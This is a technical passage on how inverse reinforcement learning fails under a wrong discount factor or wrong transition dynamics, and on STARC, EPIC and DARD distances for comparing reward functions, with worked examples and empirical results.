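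Suppose π* loses more than δ under a bad reward r and is optimal under a good reward r'. Suppose also that some demonstrator k trails π* by more under r than under r', and that k's loss under r' is within δ of the declared limit ε_k. The loss of k under r is the loss of π* plus the amount by which k trails π*, so it is greater than δ plus k's loss under r'. That sum is at least ε_k, so k exceeds the limit under r and the learner discards r. If there is such a demonstrator for every bad reward, the learner keeps only rewards under which π* loses at most δ.

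The argument works only if the declared limits are nearly exact. A limit that is too generous leaves bad rewards in the set, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits are never too strict for the rewards they want to recover. Their method needs no theory of how people make mistakes, but someone must know how much reward the mistakes lose. I expect that to be easier for a factory robot's operator, whose output can be measured, than for someone whose wishes we are trying to learn.

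The guarantee is also weaker than optimum-equivalence. A reward that is the same for every state and action makes every policy optimal, including π*, so it satisfies any limit and always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose a useful reward from the set.

They also compare their method with two estimators that fit a single reward to all the data. The first assumes entropy-maximising demonstrators and sets each person's noise level from their declared loss, while the second learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each estimator, they construct data from which their own method recovers the right set to any desired accuracy, while the estimator's reward leaves π* suboptimal by at least a fixed amount. These examples show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. The result for the first estimator fits with the theorem above, since adjusting a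 demonstrator's noise level can correct only an error of scale.

### Why scale is the error that these models forgive

The Boltzmann and MCE models both tolerate a wrong scale, but no other error if the inferred reward must get the ordering right. As the previous section showed, a continuous model that ignores the scale of the reward must predict the same policy for every reward.

One might try to avoid this by allowing the model to jump at rewards that make all policies equally good, such as the all-zero reward. For example, a Boltzmann model could divide β by the largest gap between optimal Q-values in any state, and predict uniformly random choices when that gap is zero. Doubling the reward then doesn't change the policy, which determines the ordering and nothing more. By the lemma on spare detail, this model tolerates no errors when the goal is to recover the ordering.

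A continuous model that gives each ordering of policies its own policy can't produce every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. In the problem with one state and three actions, the policies form a triangle with one corner for each action. Only the direction of the reward affects the ordering, so the orderings form a circle, plus a single point for the reward that makes all policies equal. The model maps the circle to a closed curve inside the triangle and the extra point to one policy, and together these can't fill the triangle.

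The same holds in larger environments. The space of policies has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and the space of orderings has one fewer, because rewards that differ only in scale give the same ordering. A continuous map that sends different orderings to different policies therefore cannot reach every policy.

So if a continuous model can produce every such policy and determines the ordering, its output must also depend on some other feature of the reward, and the model can tolerate errors in that feature. Rewards with the same ordering differ only by shaping, redistribution and scale. Shaping and redistribution don't affect the policies that the Boltzmann and MCE models produce, so scale is the only detail these models can get wrong.

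## Wrong discount factors and wrong transition probabilities

The learners considered so far could be wrong about how the demonstrator chooses, but they had the right environment. A learner may also have the wrong discount factor γ or transition function τ. The theorems about the three standard models already imply that these models don't tolerate such errors, because the theorems define the tolerated demonstrators by the Q-values of the true environment. Skalse and Abate extend this result to almost any model of the demonstrator.

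### A wrong discount factor

Some behavioural models return the same policy after potential shaping with their own discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes such a model with one γ and the demonstrator follows it with another, the learner's model is not optimum-robust to the error, whichever γ we use to compare policies under the learned reward. The theorem covers every environment except those with trivial transitions, in which the agent's action never affects the next state.

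Suppose the demonstrator in the two-branch example has γ = 0.5 and the learner assumes γ = 0.9. To the demonstrator, going left and choosing a is worth 0.5 and going right is worth 0.45. Shaping the reward with the demonstrator's γ, with Φ(s_R) = −1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, makes the reward −0.5 for going right and 1.9 for both actions in s_R. Going right is still worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.45 to the demonstrator, so their behaviour stays the same.

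At γ = 0.9, however, the two rewards have different optimal policies. Under the original reward, going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.81. Under the shaped reward, going left is still worth 0.9, but going right is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21.

The data are the same under both rewards, so the learner's answer at γ = 0.9 must be wrong for one of them. For instance, a Boltzmann learner given the correct β = 1 infers that left is better by 0.05. Left is the right choice under the original reward but the wrong one under the shaped reward.

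The learned reward can give the wrong best plan even at the demonstrator's own γ of 0.5, where both true rewards have the same best plan, because the data determine the reward only up to shaping with γ = 0.9. One reward that fits the data gives −0.05 for going right, −1 for b and 0 for everything else. Shaping it with γ = 0.9 and Φ(s_R) = 1 produces another reward that fits equally well but makes going right the best plan at γ = 0.5. The table gives the advantage of "left, then a" over "always right" under each reward.

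| True reward | γ used to compare plans | True advantage of left | Under the simple learned reward | Under the shaped learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | −0.31 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Original | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Shaped | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 |

Simple impatience can also mislead the learner. Suppose going right gives 0.6 at once and the actions in s_R give nothing. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 values going right at 0.6 and going left at 0.5, so they go right more often. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 mistakes this impatience for a weak interest in the reward for a, and infers that right is better by 0.1, although at γ = 0.9 left is better by 0.3.

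### Why shaping with one discount changes the best policy under another

The proof uses the same trick for any environment with non-trivial transitions. The potential is X in one state s and 0 everywhere else, so shaping a reward with discount γ₁ adds γ₁X to every step into s and subtracts X from every step out of s.

Now compute returns with a different discount, γ₂. Let n be the discounted number of steps into s, Σₜ γ₂ᵗ P(sₜ₊₁ = s). The agent can leave s only if it started there, which has probability μ0(s), or entered it one step earlier. The discounted number of steps out of s is therefore γ₂n + μ0(s), and shaping changes the expected return by

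γ₁·X·n − X·(γ₂·n + μ0(s)) = X·n·(γ₁ − γ₂) − X·μ0(s)

If the two discounts are equal, this is the same constant for every policy. Otherwise it depends on n, which can vary between policies, and a large enough X outweighs everything else in the reward. In the example, n is 1 for "always right" and 0 for "always left". With X = −1, the change for "always right" is −1 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4, which raises its value from 0.81 to 1.21.

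The argument requires a state that some policies enter more than others, and Skalse and Abate prove that one exists exactly when the transitions are non-trivial. With trivial transitions, the agent never chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

A model with discount γ₁ therefore can't determine the optimal policies at any other discount. Since the learner and the demonstrator have different discounts, the discount we use to compare policies must differ from at least one of theirs. If it differs from the learner's, the learner's model fails the ambiguity condition. If it differs from the demonstrator's, the demonstrator's model fails that condition, and no model can be robust to a demonstrator whose behaviour doesn't determine the right class.

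The theorem applies however close the two discounts are. If the demonstrator has γ = 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9, shaping with Φ(s_R) = −10 gives going right a reward of −8.9 and raises the reward in s_R to 10.9. At γ = 0.9, going right is then worth 0.91, just above the 0.9 for going left. The closer the discounts, the larger the opposing rewards needed to change the best plan. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong γ would give a similar ordering of policies, but they later proved that this is not guaranteed. A guarantee can still hold if the learner knows that the true reward belongs to some restricted set.

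Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which γ produced a given policy. There may be no correct γ for human demonstrators, since much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows.

### Wrong transition probabilities

The demonstrator and the learner may also disagree about what an action does. Suppose the demonstrator believes that going left has a 20% chance of failing and leading straight to the final state. They then value going left at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and going right at 0.81. If going left in fact always works, a Boltzmann learner that uses the true transition probabilities infers that right is better by 0.09, when left is actually better by 0.09.

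Skalse and Abate's theorem about transitions has the same form as the one about discounts. It covers any behavioural model that returns the same policy after next-state redistribution of the reward with the model's own transition function τ. If the learner assumes this model with one transition function and the demonstrator follows it with another, the learner's model is not optimum-robust to the error, even if the two functions differ for only one action in one state. This holds for every γ and every transition function used to compare policies.

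Suppose that, for the demonstrator, going left leads to s_L 80% of the time and to s_R 20% of the time, while the learner assumes it always leads to s_L. Both use γ = 0.9 again. To the demonstrator, going left is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.882, and going right is worth 0.81. If the reward for going left changes from 0 to −0.2 on arrival in s_L and 0.8 on arrival in s_R, its average is still 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the demonstrator behaves as before.

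But if going left always leads to s_L, it is worth −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 under the changed reward, so going right is better. Under the original reward, going left is better. A Boltzmann learner infers that going left is better by 0.072 in both cases, so it is wrong if the changed reward is the true one.

We can construct such a pair of rewards whenever two transition functions give different probabilities for some action a in some state s. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so we can choose a bonus for each next state such that the average bonus is zero under one distribution and negative under the other. We start with a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal, and add these bonuses for taking a in s. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change under the transition function that gives an average bonus of zero, but a is no longer optimal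 in s under the other. The rest of the proof is the same as for the discount factor, since the transition function we use to compare policies must differ from the learner's or the demonstrator's.

Most natural models meet the theorem's condition, because redistribution leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. The theorem covers any policy computed from the optimal Q-function, and would apply even if the learner saw the whole Q-function. It doesn't cover a model in which the demonstrator cares about the spread of outcomes as well as the average. For example, a risk-averse person would prefer a certain 0 to a gamble that usually gives −0.2 and sometimes 0.8, with an average of 0.

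Recorded runs show where each action led, so they give direct evidence of the transition probabilities but not of the discount factor. A learner can estimate the true probabilities from enough runs, but the demonstrator may have acted on different beliefs about them.

### An algorithm for mismatched transitions

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, had already studied a learner that assumes an entropy-maximising (MCE) expert and whose transition function differs from the expert's. They proved a tight upper bound on how much this mismatch can reduce the learner's performance. The bound depends on the ℓ1 distance between the two transition functions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

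They also proposed a version of the MCE algorithm that borrows from robust reinforcement learning, which looks for policies that still work when the environment isn't quite as expected. In experiments on finite and continuous problems, it performed more stably than the standard algorithm under mismatched transitions. Skalse and Abate cite it as an example of the algorithms IRL needs.

The bound is compatible with the theorem because Viano and colleagues measure how well the learner performs, while the theorem requires the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. When the demonstrator wrongly believed that going left could fail, a planner that followed the learned reward would go right, which violates optimum-robustness even though it loses only 0.09.

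### Using a learned reward in another environment

Even a learner with the right γ, the right τ and the right formula can run into trouble if someone uses its reward in a different environment. Skalse and Abate prove two transfer theorems:

- If redistribution with τ₁ leaves a model's policies unchanged, data from that model can't guarantee the right optimal policies under any other transition function.
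- If shaping with γ₁ leaves them unchanged, the data can't guarantee the right optimal policies at any other discount, unless the transitions are trivial.

Both theorems cover all three standard models. The proofs for a wrong γ and a wrong τ depend on results we have already discussed.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a square grid that wraps around at the edges. In the slippery version, each action moves the agent either in the intended direction or along one of the two neighbouring diagonals, with equal probability. In the deterministic version, each action always moves the agent in the intended direction. They describe two rewards that are equivalent on the slippery grid and opposite on the deterministic one.

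For example, suppose reward A gives 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left and 0 for a straight move up or down. Reward B gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left, and 0 for a straight move up or down. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. Choosing "left" earns an average of −1, and "up" and "down" average 0. A demonstrator on this grid therefore behaves the same way under both rewards. Without the slipping, the best action is "right" under A and "left" under B, so we can't tell from the data which way the demonstrator would want to go there.

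This weakens the case for IRL over behaviour cloning. A learned reward still applies in states the demonstrator never visited, but it may favour the wrong actions if actions have different effects there.

Observing the same demonstrator in several environments helps, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed for MCE demonstrators. For instance, the reward that gives −0.2 or 0.8 for going left fits the data when left sometimes leads to s_R. The learner could rule out one of the two rewards by also watching the demonstrator in the version where left always leads to s_L, because a demonstrator with the original reward would go left more often there, and one with the changed reward would go right more often. The learner must still know the transition probabilities in each environment.

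A change in the starting distribution does no harm, because neither order-equivalence nor optimum-equivalence depends on where the agent starts. Assuming the wrong starting distribution also can't make the learner's model misspecified, because none of the three standard models uses the starting distribution to compute a policy.

We could ask for a reward that orders policies correctly under every transition function. Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling always agree on this order, but so do some others. Suppose one reward gives 1 if action a₁ in state s₁ keeps the agent in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves the agent to s₂, and another reward swaps these two numbers. If all other rewards are 0, both rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, unless neither outcome can happen, in which case all policies are equal. The transfer theorems show that this weaker requirement is still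 too strict for the standard models.

A related problem arises when we know an agent's reward but not its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system maximises an observed measure of success according to an internal model of the world, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. They ask what we can then infer about its decisions after an outside change to the environment.

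In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI is then used for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the observations but lead to different choices. In one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 would succeed for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

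Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision. This condition is easier to meet if the state that the change imposes, such as the fixed blood pressure, was already common in the original environment. Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems show that knowing the demonstrator's transition function is not enough to find a reward that works in other environments. Bellot and colleagues address the opposite case, where the observer knows what the agent maximises, and show that this is not enough to predict its choices in other environments.

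## STARC distances between reward functions

Order-equivalence treats a slight misranking of policies and a complete reversal alike, so grading errors takes a distance between reward functions.

The L2 distance between two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries, doesn't measure how similarly they order policies. In the problem with one state and three actions, multiplying the reward (2, 1, 0) by 100 gives (200, 100, 0), which orders all policies the same way, but the L2 distance between the two is about 221. The rewards (0.002, 0.001, 0) and (−0.002, −0.001, 0) order all policies in opposite ways, but their L2 distance is less than 0.005.

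Researchers also check learned rewards in two other ways, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises both. The first compares the learned reward with the true one on test data. A good score there guarantees nothing about other situations, which an agent that optimises the learned reward tends to end up in. The second trains an agent on the learned reward and measures how much true reward it collects. This takes a lot of computation, a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward, and the method doesn't help in proving theorems.

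STARC distances are a family of distances between reward functions that depend only on how the two rewards order policies. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison", because the method puts each reward into a standard form and then measures the distance between the standard forms.

The definition uses norms and pseudometrics. A norm measures the length of a vector. Only the zero vector has length zero, tripling a vector triples its length, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. A pseudometric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions and never exceeds the length of a detour through a third point. Unlike a metric, it can be zero between two different points, which we need because different rewards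 can order policies identically.

### Standardising a reward

Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve the ordering of policies, so the standard form must remove exactly these three. A canonicalisation function c removes shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues require that c is linear, that c(R) differs from R only by shaping and redistribution, and that c(R₁) = c(R₂) exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only in these two ways.

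Dividing c(R) by its length under some norm n then removes the scale. If c(R) is zero, which happens when all policies are equally good, it stays zero. Writing s(R) for the result, a STARC distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

Here m can be any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the L2 distance or the angle between the two vectors. Two rewards have the same standard form exactly when they are order-equivalent, so d is zero in exactly those cases.

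One canonicalisation function is easy to compute. For any fixed policy π,

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

The method that Skalse and colleagues call Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) replaces the reward for each action with its advantage A^π(s, a) for an agent that otherwise follows π. VAL averages over next states, which removes redistribution. It also removes shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), which exactly cancels the change in the reward.

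In the two-branch example, if π chooses every action at random, V^π is 0.5 in s_L, 0.9 in s_R and 0.63 in s0. The canonical reward is −0.18 for going left, 0.18 for going right, 0.5 for a, −0.5 for b and 0 for everything else. It has the same x = −0.81 and y = 0.9 as the original reward, so it orders all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues add that V^π may come from a different environment, perhaps one where it is easy to compute. This substitution works for shaping but not for redistribution. In the example, a reward of 1,000 for reaching s_R by going left has no effect because that move is impossible. In an environment where the move sometimes happened, the 1,000 would enter V^π(s0), and two order-equivalent rewards would get different canonical forms.

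For their theorems, Skalse and Abate use another canonicalisation function, which takes all the rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution and picks the one with the smallest L2 norm. There is only one, because these rewards form a flat space, and a flat space has a single point closest to zero. With ‖·‖ for the L2 norm, their distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

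The factor of ½ keeps the distance between 0 and 1. The distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards.

With one state, shaping can only add a constant to all the rewards, so subtracting a triple's mean gives its smallest version. The reward (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1). The table compares this reward with five others.

| Second reward | Minus its mean | Angle to (1, 0, −1) | STARC distance |
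|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | 0° | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) | 60° | 0.5 |
| (3, 0, 3) | (1, −2, 1) | 90° | 0.71 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | 180° | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | None | 0.5 |

The last row holds in general. A reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from every reward that doesn't.

Rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart by the formula in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, although the paper describes them as about 0.5 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. Two rewards drawn at random in a large environment are usually almost at right angles, so 0.71 is the typical distance between unrelated rewards.

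### Distances as angles

The canonical reward with the smallest L2 norm is the orthogonal projection of the original reward onto D, the space spanned by differences between occupancy measures.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces. For each reward, the expected return rises fastest in one direction within this shape, and the STARC distance between two rewards measures the angle between their directions.

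In the two-branch example, we can draw every policy as a point in a triangle if we ignore the choices in s_R and the final state, where both actions give the same reward. The corners are "always right", "left, then a" and "left, then b". Let m be the probability of going right and n the probability of going left and choosing a. The expected return is 0.81m + 0.9n, so policies with equal returns lie on parallel straight lines. Lowering the reward in s_R from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the return to 0.45m + 0.9n, which tilts the lines and puts some pairs of policies in the wrong order. A larger tilt misranks more pairs and causes a larger loss of return.

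The VAL version of a reward generally lies outside D, so the angle between two VAL rewards can differ from the angle between their parts in D. But an invertible linear map takes the parts in D to the VAL rewards, and such a map changes angles by at most a constant factor.

### How the distance limits the loss

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

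J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left-hand side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, so a sound distance limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. This covers the case where π₁ is the best policy under the true reward and π₂ is the best under the learned reward.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such pair of policies has

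J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires that two rewards have distance zero if each makes all policies equally good. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, and complete, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

The table gives distances from the original reward in the two-branch example. The worst-case loss is the largest loss from any such switch, divided by 0.9, the difference between the best and worst returns. The VAL column uses the random policy, the L2 norm and the same factor of ½.

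| Learned reward | Distance (smallest L2) | Distance (VAL) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in s_R lowered to 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.172 | 40% |
| Inferred by a Boltzmann learner from the entropy-maximising demonstrator | 0.120 | 0.133 | 30% |
| 1 for going left and 1 for choosing a | 0.557 | 0.610 | 95% |
| The original with all signs reversed | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the first row, "always right" earns 0.81 under the true reward and 0.45 under the learned one. Going left and choosing action *a* half the time earns 0.45 under both. The two policies are equal under the learned reward, so switching to the second can lose 0.36 in true reward, which is 40% of 0.9.

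The reward in the first row gets the best plan right, while the one in the second row wrongly makes going right the best plan. The second is still closer to the true reward, because a STARC distance compares how the rewards order all policies and gives no special weight to the best one. A planner that follows the second reward loses only 0.09, whereas the first can rank policies that aren't optimal very inaccurately.

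To prove soundness, suppose that two reward functions differ by at most δ in every entry. The returns of any policy then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the second reward favours π₂ over π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the first reward. Applying this result to the standardised rewards bounds the loss in terms of the STARC distance.

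The standard form divides c(R₁) by its length n(c(R₁)), so returning to the original scale multiplies the bound by n(c(R₁)). Skalse and colleagues show that max J − min J is also a norm on canonical rewards. All norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of one another, so they can replace n(c(R₁)) with max J₁ − min J₁ and include the constant factor in U.

The proof of completeness uses the fact that the occupancy measures fill a solid region, which must contain a ball. If the angle θ between the parts of R₁ and R₂ in D is at most 90°, take a diameter of the ball along which J₂ stays constant and which leans towards R₁ as much as possible. The learned reward treats the policies at its two ends as equal, but their true returns differ by the length of the diameter times the length of R₁ in D times sin θ. If θ is more than 90°, a diameter in the direction of R₁ works, because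 J₂ falls as J₁ rises. (The published proof uses the first diameter for every angle, which fails for exactly opposite rewards, but the theorem still holds.)

Any other distance that is both sound and complete agrees with the STARC distances up to constant factors. Let d₁ and d₂ be two such distances, and let w be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. Completeness of d₁ gives L₁·d₁ ≤ w, and soundness of d₂ gives w ≤ U₂·d₂. Therefore d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)·d₂, and swapping the two gives the bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given an essentially complete answer to the question of how to measure the difference between rewards.

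I think this overstates the result, because the constants depend on the environment and can be extreme. Suppose an agent starts in state s₁ 99.9% of the time and in s₂ 0.1% of the time, chooses once between two actions, and then moves to a final state with no further reward. The second action always gives a reward of 0. The table shows two errors about the first action's reward, measured with the smallest-L2 distance.

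| True reward in s₁ and s₂ | Learned reward in s₁ and s₂ | STARC distance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 and 1 | −0.1 and 1 | 0.10 | 100% |

The first error is harmless because it affects a state the agent almost never sees. The second is disastrous, but its distance is seven times smaller. Both theorems still hold, with U at least 10 and L below 0.003 in this environment. The L2 norm counts every state equally, however rarely the agent visits it. A norm that weights each state by how often the agent starts there is also allowed, and it gives distances of about 0.001 for the first error and 1 for the second. The choice of norm can therefore matter a lot, even though all the choices are equivalent in theory.

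### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance in 2020, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonicalisation is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

EPIC draws the states S and S' and the action A from fixed distributions, regardless of where actions lead. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over random moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Skalse and colleagues show that this is half the distance between the normalised rewards under a weighted L2 norm. EPIC therefore has the same form as the STARC distance used in the theorems, except that its canonicalisation removes shaping but not redistribution.

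This was a deliberate choice, because redistribution depends on the transition probabilities and EPIC is meant to work without them. It also comes with a guarantee. According to Skalse and colleagues, Gleave and colleagues bounded the loss from optimising the learned reward, and the bound extends to any pair of policies:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R₁‖ · D_EPIC(R₁, R₂)

A single U works for every transition function and starting distribution. The weakness is the factor ‖R₁‖, which can be very large even when all policies have similar returns. In the two-branch example, we can add 1,000 to both the original reward and its negative for the impossible move from s0 to s_R by going left. The resulting rewards order policies in opposite ways, so their STARC distance is 1. Their EPIC distance with uniform distributions is below 0.01 because the shared 1,000 is much larger than the other reward values,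 so EPIC is not sound.

EPIC is not complete either. The earlier two rewards give 1 and 0.5 for two outcomes of one action, in opposite order, and 0 for everything else. They order policies the same way under every transition function, but their EPIC distance is positive. Starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is as close to 1 as we like. Because none of the standard models of the demonstrator can distinguish such rewards, Skalse and Abate don't use EPIC to grade errors in the model.

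EPIC's bound covers all environments at once, while a STARC distance applies only to the environment that defines it. A move that is impossible in one environment may be common in another, so someone who doesn't know where an agent will use a reward has good reason to include that move when comparing rewards. Skalse and colleagues reply that we can compute the STARC distance with the transition function of whichever environment we care about, and that VAL needs only samples from that function, but this helps only once we have access to the environment.

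Wulfe and colleagues tried to include the transition probabilities in 2022 with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). The formula resembles EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a possible successor of s, and S'' is a possible successor of s'. DARD gives the same canonical form to rewards that differ by shaping. But its last term combines a successor of s with a successor of s', and the agent may be unable to move from the first to the second. The canonical reward can therefore depend on impossible moves. It also generally differs from R by more than shaping, so it may not have R's policy ordering, and canonicalising it again can change it further.

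Skalse and colleagues show that DARD is not complete, using an example with three states in a ring where both actions move the agent to the next state. Two rewards are zero for every possible move, but for impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. All policies are equally good under each reward, yet the DARD distance between the rewards is positive. It is less clear whether DARD is sound, because Wulfe and colleagues gave no bound on the loss and Skalse and colleagues don't construct a case of small distance and large loss.

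| Distance | Changes it ignores | Uses the transition probabilities? | Upper bound on loss | Lower bound on worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | No | Relative to ‖R₁‖, in every environment | No |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | Yes | None given | No |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | Yes | Relative to max J₁ − min J₁ | Yes |

### Tests on random environments

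Skalse and colleagues tested how well these distances track the loss in practice. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and compared the first reward of each pair with 16 rewards spaced evenly on the way to the second, making 49,152 comparisons. They needed the intermediate rewards because two random rewards are almost always close to perpendicular.

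For each comparison, they found the best policy under each reward and measured how much return it lost under the other, as a share of the range of returns. They then correlated the average of the two losses with each distance. They tested 223 measures, combining six canonicalisations (one of which left the reward unchanged) with different norms for the normalising and measuring steps.

| Canonicalisation | Correlation with L2 for both steps | Best correlation with any norms |
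|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and eight of the ten best measures used VAL. The best measure, at 0.876, isn't a STARC distance, because it used a version of VAL that skips the average over next states. Its final distance used a norm that weights each move by its probability. This ignores impossible moves and may have much the same effect as removing redistribution.

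The choice of norms mattered almost as much as the canonicalisation. Among the normalised VAL distances, which are all equivalent up to constant factors, the correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. DARD with its best norms had a slightly higher correlation than VAL with the L2 norm. Correlations were much lower without normalisation, and none exceeded 0.171 for VAL.

The design of the test probably favored VAL. Skalse and colleagues set up the environments so that an action could typically lead to only about five of the 32 states, but they drew random rewards for all 32. Most of each reward function therefore covered impossible transitions, which VAL ignores and EPIC doesn't. A handwritten reward might contain much less of this irrelevant detail, while a neural network's output for transitions it never saw in training might contain a lot.

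The test also measured only the loss from following the best policy under the wrong reward, whereas the theorems are about the worst loss over all pairs of policies. It left out the smallest-L2 version that Skalse and Abate use in their theorems, because that version takes too much computation at this scale.

### Estimating the distance in a continuous environment

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but anyone who can sample from an environment can estimate a VAL distance there. One way is to fix a policy, train a neural network to predict its value function, and replace the sums in the norms with averages over sampled moves. Skalse and colleagues did this for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Each state is described by 11 numbers and each action by 2. The true reward was minus the distance to the target, with a penalty for large movements.

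They compared it with four other rewards, this time without the factor of ½, so exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart and rewards at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| Adds a second, less important target | Small | 1.257 |
| Random linear function of the state, action and next state | About 1.41 | 1.378 |
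| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but their values are wrong. Skalse and colleagues think the first estimate is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so sampling errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. They don't consider this a fundamental problem for ranking rewards by how close they are to the true one. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a learned reward is close enough to use, because a reward that orders all policies correctly had an estimated distance of 0.897, nearly half the distance between the true reward and its opposite.

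## Tolerance up to a bounded error

With a distance between rewards, tolerance can be a matter of degree. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate take a distance d and a number ε, and call a model f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets the four conditions for exact tolerance with two of them relaxed:

- Matching condition: whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
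- Ambiguity condition: whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.

The range condition and the requirement that f and g differ stay the same. A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they order all policies the same way, so 0-robustness under a STARC distance is equivalent to order-robustness. A model that is 0-robust to an error is also ε-robust to it for every ε > 0, so a wrong β or a wrong entropy weight is still harmless.

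In the problem with one state and three actions, suppose the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0). The reward (1, 0.68, 0) is 0.1 away from it. Under this second reward, the middle action has the same expected return as a mixture that takes the best action 68% of the time and the worst action otherwise. Under the true reward, the mixture's expected return is 0.68 and the middle action's is 0.5. Someone who relied on the second reward could therefore choose the middle action over the mixture, so an ε of 0.1 can mean a loss of 18% of the range of returns.

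### Small errors can add up

If A is within ε of B and B is within ε of C, then A and C can still be 2ε apart. This is why several lemmas about exact tolerance fail when ε is above zero. Suppose only four rewards are possible and they lie along a line:

| Reward | Position | Policy under f | Policy under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | π₁ | π₂ |
| R₂ | ε | π₂ | π₁ |
| R₃ | ε | π₂ | π₃ |
| R₄ | 2ε | π₃ | π₂ |

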